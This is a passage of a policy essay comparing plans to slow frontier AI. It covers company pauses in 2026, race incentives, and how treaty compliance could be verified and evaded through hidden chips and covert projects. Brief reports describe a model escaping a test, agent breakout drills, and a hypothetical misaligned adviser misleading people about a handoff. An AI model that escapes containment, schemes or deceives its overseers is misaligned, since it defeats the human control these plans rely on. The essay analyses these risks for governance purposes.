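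China is unlikely to submit its models to an American agency, so the gap between the countries will remain an estimate. The crackdown on distillation could still improve that estimate. If Chinese models fall further behind over the next year while American export controls stay the same, copying was probably an important part of their progress, and an American slowdown would slow China too. If the gap stays at six or seven months, Chinese companies can probably keep going without American models to copy, and the United States could pause for little longer than the gap.

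## Will developers accept costly limits?

A lead gives a company time, but its leaders still have to choose to spend that time on safety while the company loses income and its rivals catch up.

The plans require very different sacrifices. Plan A's inspections, open research and government-set pace would remove most of what sets developers apart from their competitors. The MIRI draft would end the frontier business. Plan C requires only one company to act, but that company has to stop making its AI more capable just when more capable AI has become most valuable. Resilience plans require less, mainly incident reports, outside testing and some delay before release.

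It also matters who sets the limit. A company that sets its own limit can drop it at any time. A company can also promise to slow down for as long as its rivals do, but then it has to know whether they are slowing down. A law binds every company in the country, including those that object.

Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the policy in force since 24 February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

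### What companies did in 2026

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", the request that the Institute for Progress later examined. It had 1,134 signers at first, and more joined later (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The signers include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026). They asked for the tools to slow AI development, but did not ask for a slowdown. Their main reason, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, was that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

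OpenAI slowed some of its work anyway. In early August it stopped activities involving its next model, Astra, that didn't meet new security requirements (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. The pause covered the latest models it meant to release. Smaller training runs continued while the largest planned run stayed on hold, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that hold ended on 28 August. Three days later, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

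OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a model in training got limited access to the internet. This time it stopped training and testing its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that it resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its systems, fixed the flaws they found and cut training off from the internet. It announced all this on 23 October. METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a separate review, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that they hadn't verified OpenAI's repairs.

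On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still listed it as an example of a model the company was holding back.

Meanwhile, the companies' leaders had begun to discuss slowing down together. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed three steps:

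1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach terms with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the proposal, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, however, implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported.

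On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added proposals for legislation and described what Anthropic had done voluntarily. The company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (WPXI) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on stronger models to safety projects. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop later ones.

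So by early December OpenAI's training pauses were over, while Anthropic's delay had about a month left to run.

### Why it is hard to slow down alone

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies to companies the same game that Root used for the United States and China. Suppose two companies each decide whether to slow down or race, and earn these invented profits over the next year, in billions of dollars:

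| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A earns 50, B earns 50 | A earns 20, B earns 70 |
| A races | A earns 70, B earns 20 | A earns 40, B earns 40 |

A earns 20 more by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and earn 40 each, although they would have earned 50 each if both had slowed down.

There are three ways out, one for each kind of limit. Suppose A's models have just escaped from a test, and A expects that continuing to race without repairs would cost it 25 in lawsuits and lost customers. Slowing down is now better for A even if B races, so A sets its own limit. Once A has made the repairs, it no longer expects that loss and goes back to racing. OpenAI's pauses in August and September look a lot like this.

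Suppose A instead promises to slow down until it notices B racing, and then to race too. If B can race unnoticed for a fraction *x* of the year, it earns 70*x* + 40(1 − *x*), which is more than 50 only if *x* is above one third. The promise therefore deters B from racing if A would notice within four months. During a takeoff, A would have to notice much sooner, because four months of secret racing might decide who wins.

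A law could fine any company that races. A fine of 30 would reduce the payoff from racing from 70 to 40 if the rival slows down, and from 40 to 10 if the rival races, so both companies would slow down without having to trust each other.

The table leaves out harm to everyone else, which a company has little financial reason to count. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a legal limit on risk itself, with outside assessors deciding how much risk each company creates. A company would then have a reason to choose safer algorithms even if they were ten times less efficient. The project's illustrative limit is 1 percent existential risk per month, which would add up to about 11 percent over a year (1 − 0.99^12).

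A reader's comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) puts numbers on the argument that a careful company shouldn't drop out of the race. It supposes that things go well 80 percent of the time if Anthropic builds the most powerful AI and 60 percent of the time if a rival does, so stopping looks like a bad bet. But the argument is weaker if staying in the race doesn't guarantee winning it. If Anthropic would win half the time, the chance of a good outcome is 70 percent. If its presence also hurries everyone enough to take 10 points off both original figures, the chance falls to 60 percent, the same as if it had dropped out.

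### Agreeing with competitors

If no company wants to slow down alone, they could agree to slow down together. In a letter on 4 September, the lawmakers behind three state AI laws called on the companies to work together to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). But when Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated pause, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned that competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking antitrust law. Another article in Lawfare suggests that the US authorities could say in advance that they will weigh the benefits of safety cooperation instead of treating it as automatically illegal. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination would need the government's support.

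Companies would also have to agree on what to measure. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared capability thresholds that no developer would cross without showing its safeguards were good enough. OpenAI wants to define them mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own scores, but outsiders can't check them, and its proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds.

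OpenAI had a practical reason for wanting common standards. It says that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that it can't tell whether other companies follow comparable rules. A company can't make its restraint depend on its rivals' restraint if it doesn't know whether they are holding back.

### How much money is at stake?

Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. In late September, Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI's was nearly $70 billion, up from the roughly $40 billion reported in August. Bloomberg reported the same week that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If both OpenAI figures are right, investors would be paying about 20 times its annualised revenue. They would only do that if they expected fast growth, and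 a long pause would threaten that growth more than it would threaten current revenue.

Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, and its shares began trading on 19 November. Alberto notes that some readers had dismissed Amodei's September essay as marketing ahead of the offering. That explanation fits the November delay less well, because Anthropic announced the delay after it had raised the money.

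WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Shares rise for many reasons, so this doesn't prove that investors liked the delay, but the delay didn't frighten them. They may have thought that safety was good for business, or that a six-week delay would cost the company little.

### Two readings of the record

An optimist can say that companies make real sacrifices once the danger is evident, so competition doesn't make restraint impossible. OpenAI held back a model it could have sold, and stopped its most important training twice in two months. Anthropic moved staff away from the work that earns its future income. It also says that no incident prompted its delay, so it wasn't just repairing something that had broken.

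A sceptic can answer that each of these limits was short, and that the company that set it could also define and lift it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model is too dangerous, while applying it. On 21 September, the day after OpenAI's second pause began, its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* still listed an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals.

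People also disagree about how much Anthropic gives up by delaying. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model of AI progress to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, since Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was just the usual gap between two training runs. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably come forward if such a public claim were false.

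The 14-day wait may matter more. If Anthropic kept to it throughout a takeoff, Lifland estimates that it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland thinks would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. His numbers are very uncertain, and he co-wrote Plan A and wants a much longer slowdown. But it makes sense that keeping new models out of research would slow a company more than starting one training run late.

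The effect of a slowdown also depends on how fast the company was moving before it. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI. At that rate, even if Anthropic had stopped all work for six weeks, it would have made as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as in about 92 weeks at the old speed.

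The promise to give outside evaluators access is a small test of what happens when a commitment becomes inconvenient. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz says that Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in but haven't given them the full access an employee has, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. He is also unconvinced by Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find this out.

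The sceptical reading explains more of the record so far. Companies have accepted useful limits that fix a known fault or delay them by weeks. As far as the public knows, none has let a rival overtake it for the sake of safety, as Plan C may require. Still, the short pauses of 2026 don't show that a company would refuse a long one, because an 11-day pause is the right length if the repairs take 11 days.

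### What would tell the two readings apart

A long pause that a rival exploits would be the best evidence. Google may already be taking advantage of a pause by OpenAI. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to Amodei's proposals, counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. The optimists would have a strong case if OpenAI lost many customers to Google and still kept the model back until it met a standard published in advance, whereas the sceptics would have one if OpenAI revised the standard and released the model with the same faults.

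January will provide another test. Anthropic could publish its goals for the delay and let its evaluators judge whether it had met them. If they said it hadn't, and the company waited longer while its rivals trained their next models, it would clearly have accepted a costly limit. Starting in January as planned would be harder to interpret, because the work might actually be finished.

Companies could also give someone else the power to stop them. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous training and releases, and OpenAI, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, asks for government measures that "shift incentives". A company gives up little by supporting regulation in general, so backing a particular bill that would have delayed its own next model would be stronger evidence that it accepts costly limits.

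### If one company refuses, or all of them do

Refusal by developers could do less damage to an agreement between governments than to a plan that relies on a careful company. Plan A predicts that the leading developers will oppose the deal, but a government that wanted it could force them to comply. If all the companies refused, they would lobby together, and officials would have to write technical rules without much help from the people who understand the systems best. Some of the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" might help anyway.

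Plan C fails at once if the company in the lead refuses. If a close rival refuses, the leader can pause only until that rival catches up. If all the leading companies refuse, the remaining option is Greenblatt's Plan D, in which a small team in each company does what safety work it can.

Deterrence can work without developers' consent, because a foreign government can threaten even a company that ignores every limit. But one reckless American developer could provoke attacks that also hit its careful competitors, especially if they rent space in the same data centres. If every developer raced, governments would have to rely on sabotage more often, which would create more chances for a mistake.

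Under a resilience plan, defenders have only as much time to prepare as the least careful developer gives them. If four companies keep a new hacking ability to themselves for six months and a fifth releases it immediately, hospitals get no extra time. If no developer holds anything back or reports incidents, defenders learn about each new ability when somebody uses it against them.

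## Can compliance be verified?

OpenAI has complained that it can't tell whether other companies follow rules like its own. Two governments that signed a treaty would have the same problem, and each would have to assume the other was using its intelligence services to hide violations.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the work into four checks:

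1. A declared model really came from the training its developer reported.
2. The model, its data and its code obey the rules.
3. Known data centres did nothing beyond what their owners declared.
4. Nobody has hidden data centres or large collections of chips.

The verification proposals discussed here cover only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, which leaves out small firms and most universities. Even perfect verification would show only that a country had followed the rules, not that the rules were strict enough.

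### From the chip factory to the workload

Verification could start with chip manufacturing. According to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips, so investigators could compare its production records with the chips buyers say they own.

In Plan A, as Hamamoto describes it, companies that bought more than 10,000 H100s or the equivalent declare their holdings first. Within a year, everyone with more than 0.001 percent of the world's AI computing power has to account for it. About 1 percent of sales remain untraced, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or because owners had retired the chips. Satellite images locate half of the missing chips in data centres, and both governments offer money and amnesty to anyone who reports the rest.

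Today's estimates are much rougher. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* contrasts the planned total with the roughly 25,000 such chips that two senior Biden administration officials thought China had. There was no direct proof that China had 115,000 or could get them.

Governments would then move the chips into registered data centres, where inspectors could count them and watch who goes in and out. Counting doesn't show what the chips are doing, though. A design by MIRI's Naci Cankaya is meant to show this without giving away the owner's secrets. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes roughly these steps:

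1. Devices called network taps copy the data that passes between servers.
2. They turn each piece of data into a hash, a short code that would come out differently if anyone changed the data. The inspectors get the hashes, and the owner keeps the data.
3. Later, the inspectors pick hashes at random, and the owner has to put the matching data into a sealed computer system on the site.
4. That system runs the work again, checks it against the rules and releases only an answer in a form both sides agreed on beforehand.

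The owner can't swap in innocent records afterwards because their hashes wouldn't match.

Random checks are enough because a cheater has to escape every one. Suppose a data centre runs a million jobs a day, 100 of them forbidden, and inspectors check 1,000. They have about a 10 percent chance of catching a forbidden job on any given day, but a 95 percent chance within a month. A violation that took a single afternoon would probably go undetected.

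Cankaya wants this much detail because totals, such as the number of operations in a training run, reveal too little. The hardest violation to catch is an approved model secretly doing forbidden work, which from outside looks like any other use of that model.

### Six layers, three of them nearly ready

Network taps are one of six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues describe. The time estimates for the first two come from *Article V*, a commentary on a proposed treaty that would gather AI chips in monitored places.

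| Layer | What it contributes | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | The chips keep records of their own work | A rival may have tampered with them, and insecure chips may need replacing | Perhaps four years of research, then time to make the chips |
| Network taps | Data between chips has to match the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips | One to two years if governments already track the chips |
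| Sensors, such as power meters | Total activity has to match the declared work | Unsolved technical problems | Needs research and manufacturing |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Accomplices may be few and loyal | Nearly ready |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent stories | People may lie successfully | Nearly ready |
| National intelligence | Spies look for violations without the rival's consent | Other countries can't easily check the evidence | Already in use |

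Baker and colleagues think each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance without the others. They also call the layers largely independent. If each layer missed a violation half the time, and the misses were unrelated, all six would miss it less than 2 percent of the time. But an unusually loyal team could defeat all three layers that rely on people, and one clever trick might defeat all three technical ones. If the layers in each group always failed together, but the two groups failed independently, they would miss 25 percent of violations.

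Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers of verification until the research makes substantial progress. *Verification for International AI Governance* says in its summary table that governments couldn't verify compliance with rules for data centres today, but could after five years of serious effort.

The estimates of one to two years and of five years are for different verification tasks. In its first year, Plan A pauses all new training, so its devices only have to show that a data centre is running existing models. A system that allows only some training has to distinguish permitted training from forbidden training. Because a pause is easier to check, governments have a reason to begin with one even if they want AI to keep advancing.

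Much of this years-long effort also remains to be done. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* says parts of the equipment for existing data centres are in progress but need more work. Cankaya's requirements, which are not forecasts, are that the system take weeks or months to install and add less than 10 percent to the cost of the hardware, preferably less than 1 percent. He wants experts to find the flaws on paper before anyone attacks a prototype in a laboratory. In 2026, the Institute for Progress was still recommending that government and industry set up places to test such hardware.

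### A covert project in Plan A

Summaries of Plan A often say that governments could track 98.5 percent of existing chips. Hamamoto traces the figure to Scott Alexander's blog post and notes that in the scenario, each side becomes confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent.

The AI Futures Project has also modelled deliberate cheating. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal and did it well, it could probably hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power, with a median estimate of about 1.5 million H100 equivalents. In Plan A's story about a covert project, the project has 500,000 H100 equivalents, out of roughly 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029.

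One of the plan's authors estimated that a secret project would have one-thirtieth of the leading companies' earlier computing power, and gave it around a 10 percent chance of building AI that beats the top human experts before 2040 without being detected. The same author saw about a 50 percent chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously weaken by then, so a secret project succeeding isn't the most likely way for the plan to fail.

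The covert project's speed depends on how much research relies on computing power. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that a tenth of the computing power makes a takeoff six times slower, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to eight times. If the same relationship holds further down, a takeoff with one-thirtieth of the computing power would be about 14 times slower. A takeoff that would have taken the leading companies one year, starting in 2029, would take the covert project until about 2043.

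This leaves little margin. If a tenfold cut in computing power makes research only five times slower, the covert project finishes around the end of 2039. At the low end of the interval, it finishes in 2035. The low overall chance therefore also depends on catching the project while it is still running.

A covert project's progress also depends on what it can steal. A copy of an expert-level model would let it skip most of the research. In the scenario, the countries quickly become confident that they can prevent such theft, and AI development resumes in January 2030. The researchers say this date could slip without harming the plan, but it matters that everyone can eventually agree on whether theft is possible. They add that their team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

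### What if 5 percent is hidden?

The next table extends the same rough model. It assumes that the leading company had 15 million H100 equivalents, 30 times as many as the covert project has in Plan A's story, and would have needed one year for its takeoff. The 20 percent yearly risk of detection is invented.

| Share hidden in one project | Chips | Time to finish | Chance of finishing undetected |
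|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 500,000 | 14 years | 4% |
| 0.75% | 1.5 million | 6 years | 26% |
| 5% | 10 million | 1.4 years | 73% |

Extra chips speed up the cheater's project and shorten the time it has to stay hidden. If the leading company had 45 million chips instead, the 5 percent project would take about three years, which is still far too fast for Plan A.

A project that size would be harder to hide. Ten million H100s would draw about 7 gigawatts for the chips alone, roughly the output of seven large nuclear reactors, although newer chips would need less. Even with a 60 percent risk of detection each year, the project would have about a 28 percent chance of finishing undetected.

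If 5 percent of chips were missing, they would be much less dangerous scattered among hundreds of smugglers than held by one government. Inspectors therefore need to know how large a single hidden project could be, which they can't determine from the total number of missing chips alone.

### Better algorithms, fewer chips

All these numbers rest on the assumption that dangerous AI needs a lot of chips. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement expects researchers to find and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Inspectors could then account for every large data centre and still miss dangerous AI being developed elsewhere.

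If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient every year, a training run that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^21 in ten years. The MIRI draft would allow anyone to keep 16 H100s, which would finish that run in two or three days.

Another reader replies that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress helps only those with a lot of computing power. If small projects benefited from a tenth of the progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, the same ten years would reduce their costs only threefold. The true share is one of the most important unknowns in the plan, and the AI Futures Project lists it among the questions it wants people to study.

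Plan A also tries to slow improvements in algorithms by relying mostly on larger training runs for progress. A participant in the same discussion suggests heavily restricting the supply of chips and letting algorithms improve instead. The participant thinks this might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. This approach would be easier to enforce, because chips are easier to find than ideas, but every improvement in algorithms would make the remaining chips more dangerous.

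The first reader would instead make research secret and station Chinese officials permanently in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. A third person points out that both governments would then learn about any extremely efficient method, and either could run it in secret. Publishing the method would spread it even further. Once such a method exists, inspectors have little to check, whether research is secret or open.

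New hardware could also make compliance harder to verify. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog expects computers that exploit physical processes directly to become practical around 2030 to 2035, and to use far less energy than today's chips. This forecast is a guess based on early laboratory results, but governments can't track components that aren't on their list. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) says the plan assumes about ten years before untrackable computing becomes feasible.

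Training AI on many ordinary computers linked together is a smaller worry for now. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful training run across scattered sites reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and even that used AI chips. Training one frontier model on phones and home computers would take an estimated 5 to 10 percent of the world's supply, which nobody could do secretly. The Oxford report, however, assumes that developers will learn to train across many small data centres with little loss, so inspectors would have to visit those too.

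### Inspections and secrets

The access that lets a rival check compliance could also help it steal models or prepare an attack. In Cankaya's design, confidential data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form. Each side makes its own security-critical chips, so neither has to trust the other's. But inspectors still enter the site, and a hostile government could build a replica of the system and practise attacks on it until one worked. Cankaya calls this part underdeveloped and asks cybersecurity experts for help with it.

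Some people fear the monitoring more than the cheating it is meant to detect. Another reader of the AI Futures Project's blog says that letting two governments monitor all computing would be at least as frightening as superintelligence. Baker and colleagues agree that verification could concentrate information and power. They propose monitoring only large-scale computing and, if the equipment could also shut chips down, requiring several parties to approve its use.

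Inspectors would also have to deal with ambiguous evidence. If a hash doesn't match, the owner may have cheated, or a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit. Suppose a country would gain 10 units by cheating and lose 50 if caught. A detection risk above 20 percent should deter it. If the country could explain away half of the detections as faults, the risk would have to be above 40 percent. But treating every fault as cheating would soon wreck the agreement.

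Cankaya therefore wants both sides to agree on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that always ends in a finding of error or malice. Plan A needs something similar at the political level. A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan says it has no procedure for settling disputes before the two countries start destroying each other's data centres, and suggests this would lead to regular crises like the Cuban Missile Crisis. Even with very good instruments, people will have to decide what the evidence means.

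### Cheating just to slow the other side

The AI Futures Project argues that a covert project with less than a 10 percent chance of victory isn't worth attempting. A reader objects that China could gain without winning, because signing the deal would slow America down while China kept a secret project going in case it succeeded.

But China would also benefit from America's slowdown if it complied, so the slowdown can't be a reason to cheat after signing. Cheating adds a small chance of victory but puts the slowdown at risk, because America would speed up again if it caught China. The objection works better as a warning about who will sign. A government that never meant to comply could still find the deal attractive, so its signature is weak evidence that it intends to comply.

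Another reader describes the bargain as America giving up some of its lead to gain several years of alignment research, knowing that China will cheat a little and eventually leave. On those terms, the deal can work with imperfect verification, provided the cheating stays too small to matter for as long as the research takes.

### Lessons from nuclear inspectors

Mauricio Baker, first author on the six-layer report, had earlier studied nuclear treaties in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). He concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of checking AI projects that use thousands of specialised chips would be no worse than those nuclear arms control has managed. Governments would need affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets. They would also need to set up an incomplete system early, with the legal powers and precedents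 to close its gaps quickly once political will existed.

Iraq shows why those powers matter. It had joined the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and inspectors regularly visited the sites it declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered a secret weapons programme at other sites. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency approved stronger rules that give inspectors wider access, but only in countries that accept them. In 2003 the United States made the opposite mistake and invaded Iraq over weapons it no longer had. Under an AI agreement, too, inspectors could miss a real violation, or a government could act on one that didn't exist.

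The Cold War also suggests that governments should fund verification technology before they have a deal, because they may not be able to reach one without it. According to the Oxford report, new ways to verify missiles gave governments more options in the 1980s and eventually made possible the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles.

The comparison with nuclear weapons makes AI compliance look easier to verify than it is. The computing power needed for a given level of AI shrinks every year, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not. A data centre can switch from permitted to forbidden work in minutes without looking any different from outside. A country can also copy a finished model as often as it likes.

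The most important difference between nuclear and AI agreements is that a small violation could matter far more in AI. When each side has thousands of warheads, hiding ten more changes little, so nuclear inspectors can tolerate some error. A single hidden AI project might be decisive if it reached superintelligence. AI is easier to police in one respect, because chips become outdated within years and a hidden stockpile loses value unless the cheater can keep adding to it.

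### Late, partial or defeated

International agreements would suffer most if verification devices arrived late. Governments could still begin with declarations, inspections and a pause, but without the devices they would have to trust each other about what happens inside data centres. In Hamamoto's account of Plan C's story, the talks fail on this point because China insists on checking compliance itself and America won't let Chinese inspectors in.

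An agreement could work with only partial verification if its rules covered only what inspectors could check. If inspectors could count chips but not identify workloads, governments could limit the total supply of chips, but a ban on particular research methods would be hard to enforce. If a cheater evaded verification entirely, the honest side might be worse off than with no agreement, because it would slow down without knowing that it was losing its lead.

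Plans that rely on one careful leading company don't need verification until that company tries to turn its lead into a lasting agreement. If verification devices are delayed, the company may lose its lead before they arrive. Partial verification could still help, because network taps could also show whether American companies were obeying an American law. A company that wrongly believed its rivals had paused might use up its whole lead before finding out.

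Verification is harder for deterrence, because a state has to monitor projects whose owners don't cooperate. The Oxford report says spying and satellites can broadly show what a rival is doing, such as investing in chips and power, but are of limited use for finding out what its computers are doing. In November, for example, Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest. That estimate helps a government decide where to look, but it can't show whether the chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to automate AI research. MAIM treats automating AI research as a reason for sabotage.

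The Institute for Progress wants intelligence agencies to develop better ways to monitor a rival's computing without its consent. If those methods aren't ready in time, governments will have to guess which projects to threaten. If they work only partly, a rival could build a large, visible data centre for customers and run the dangerous project elsewhere. A rival that learned to fool them completely could even provoke an attack on a harmless site.

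Resilience depends least on verifying compliance, because most repairs help against any attacker. But defence plans are based on the AI that people know about, and if a covert project got two years ahead of that, the first sign might be an attack nobody had prepared for.

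## Can governments do their part?

Inspectors who catch a cheater achieve nothing unless a government acts on what they find. Governments also have to write the rules, pay the inspectors and still want the agreement several elections later. What the plans call competent government is really four abilities:

1. Understanding. Officials know what the most capable AI can do and how fast it is improving, without depending entirely on what companies tell them.
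2. Deciding in time. They choose a response while it can still work.
3. Acting. They have the legal power, money and staff to carry it out.
4. Persisting. The policy survives elections and lawsuits.

A government can have one ability without the others. In 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, officials expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, and that they now expected it in 2026. Their understanding had changed, but the EU was still working with the old budget.

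Plan A needs all four. Its regulators judge which training methods are too dangerous, its presidents settle disputes, and the deal has to last through the 2030s. The MIRI draft requires fewer judgements about new models once the halt is in place, but much more persistence. Suppose each presidential election has an 80 percent chance of leaving the policy intact. A deal signed in 2029 would have a 64 percent chance of surviving the elections of 2032 and 2036, while a 30-year halt would have a 21 percent chance of surviving seven elections.

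Plan C needs little from governments until the leading company wants help restraining its rivals. Deterrence depends on governments, mostly through their existing intelligence agencies, understanding the situation and deciding quickly. For resilience, governments must be able to provide thousands of hospitals and water companies with money and technical help for years.

### A wise America by design

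Kokotajlo said on a Lawfare podcast that Plan A is deliberately a bit optimistic about the government's choices. Alexander gives a reason in *Introducing Plan A*: the plan is meant to be a "floor". When a politician proposes banning data centres, or weakening safety rules to compete with China, voters can ask where that would lead and whether it would be better than Plan A. They can only make that comparison if somebody has described Plan A working.

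By contrast, *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK's Government Office for Science, describes five futures that leave out any policy response by the British government, so that officials can test policies against them. This is a good way to identify problems a government might face, while the AI Futures Project's method is better suited to exploring what a solution might achieve. We can't learn from either method whether a real government is able to carry out the solution.

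Friedman thinks America's government couldn't carry out Plan A. He argues that governments are competent at particular tasks, and that fear, however great, won't make them competent at others. China is good at directing companies and building infrastructure, but bad at openness. America has strong courts and private expertise, but struggles to direct companies quickly. In his view, Plan A assumes each country has the other's strengths. American laboratories are private property, Congress controls spending, and formal treaties need the Senate's consent. Outside evaluators could supply some of the expertise officials lack, but they can't give an agency legal authority.

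*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* gives a partial answer, which is that the president can already take control of a company's work under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, or use export controls to stop it from releasing a model. A reader objects that using these powers takes a lot of political capital and that the government might lose in court. Even if it won, emergency powers are better suited to stopping something for a few months than to running inspections for ten years.

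A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement imagines how regulators could fail. An Indian company finds a way to make its AI subtly smarter and publishes too few details for anyone to be sure what it did. The American regulator has only 200 staff, because an agency can't easily more than double in size each year. Fifty of them joined to protect fish from a data centre in the ocean. By the time the regulator makes progress with its Indian counterparts, other companies have probably copied the method. A month later, tests suggest that the AIs may be scheming more. The regulator takes another month to reach the president, who has to give a speech about the fish and is busy with a war.

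The reader concludes that regulators could at most halve the speed at which algorithms improve, and would do better to restrict chips and chip factories. This is a good argument for regulating things officials can count. Greenblatt, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks Plan A could work even with fairly poor implementation, because verification and strong transparency would achieve a lot by themselves.

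When a critic of the AI Futures Project's plan asked for formal procedures for international disputes, Kokotajlo gave a similar defence. He said the team had debated how much structure to impose, and that countries improvising case by case, with all research in the open, would still do better than they do now. That may be true, but it only helps if disputes arise slowly enough for governments to handle them that way.

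### Advisers who arrive late

Later in the story, Plan A relies on AI forecasters to improve public decisions. Carl Shulman, a researcher whom 80,000 Hours interviewed, argues that credible AI advisers could have let governments avoid the Covid pandemic. Leaders can now ignore a warning and later call that an understandable mistake. If following AI advice had a long record of success, ignoring it would look more like falsifying a company's accounts.

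AI advisers could help governments understand and decide, but not in time for the most important decision. In Plan A, the president has to seek the deal in 2029, before these advisers have had years to earn anyone's trust.

Relying on AI advice is also in tension with the rest of the plan. In the mid-2030s, developers keep their AIs under guard because the AIs might be misaligned, while voters and politicians take advice from similar systems. People could check the advisers' short-term forecasts and compare advisers from different companies. But a misaligned adviser could be accurate for years and then mislead people about whether a handoff was safe.

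*What's important in AI for epistemics* suggests a government agency that is non-partisan in practice and uses AI to inform decisions. Such an agency would be most useful if governments set it up early, when its mistakes would still do little harm.

### If Washington takes over the companies

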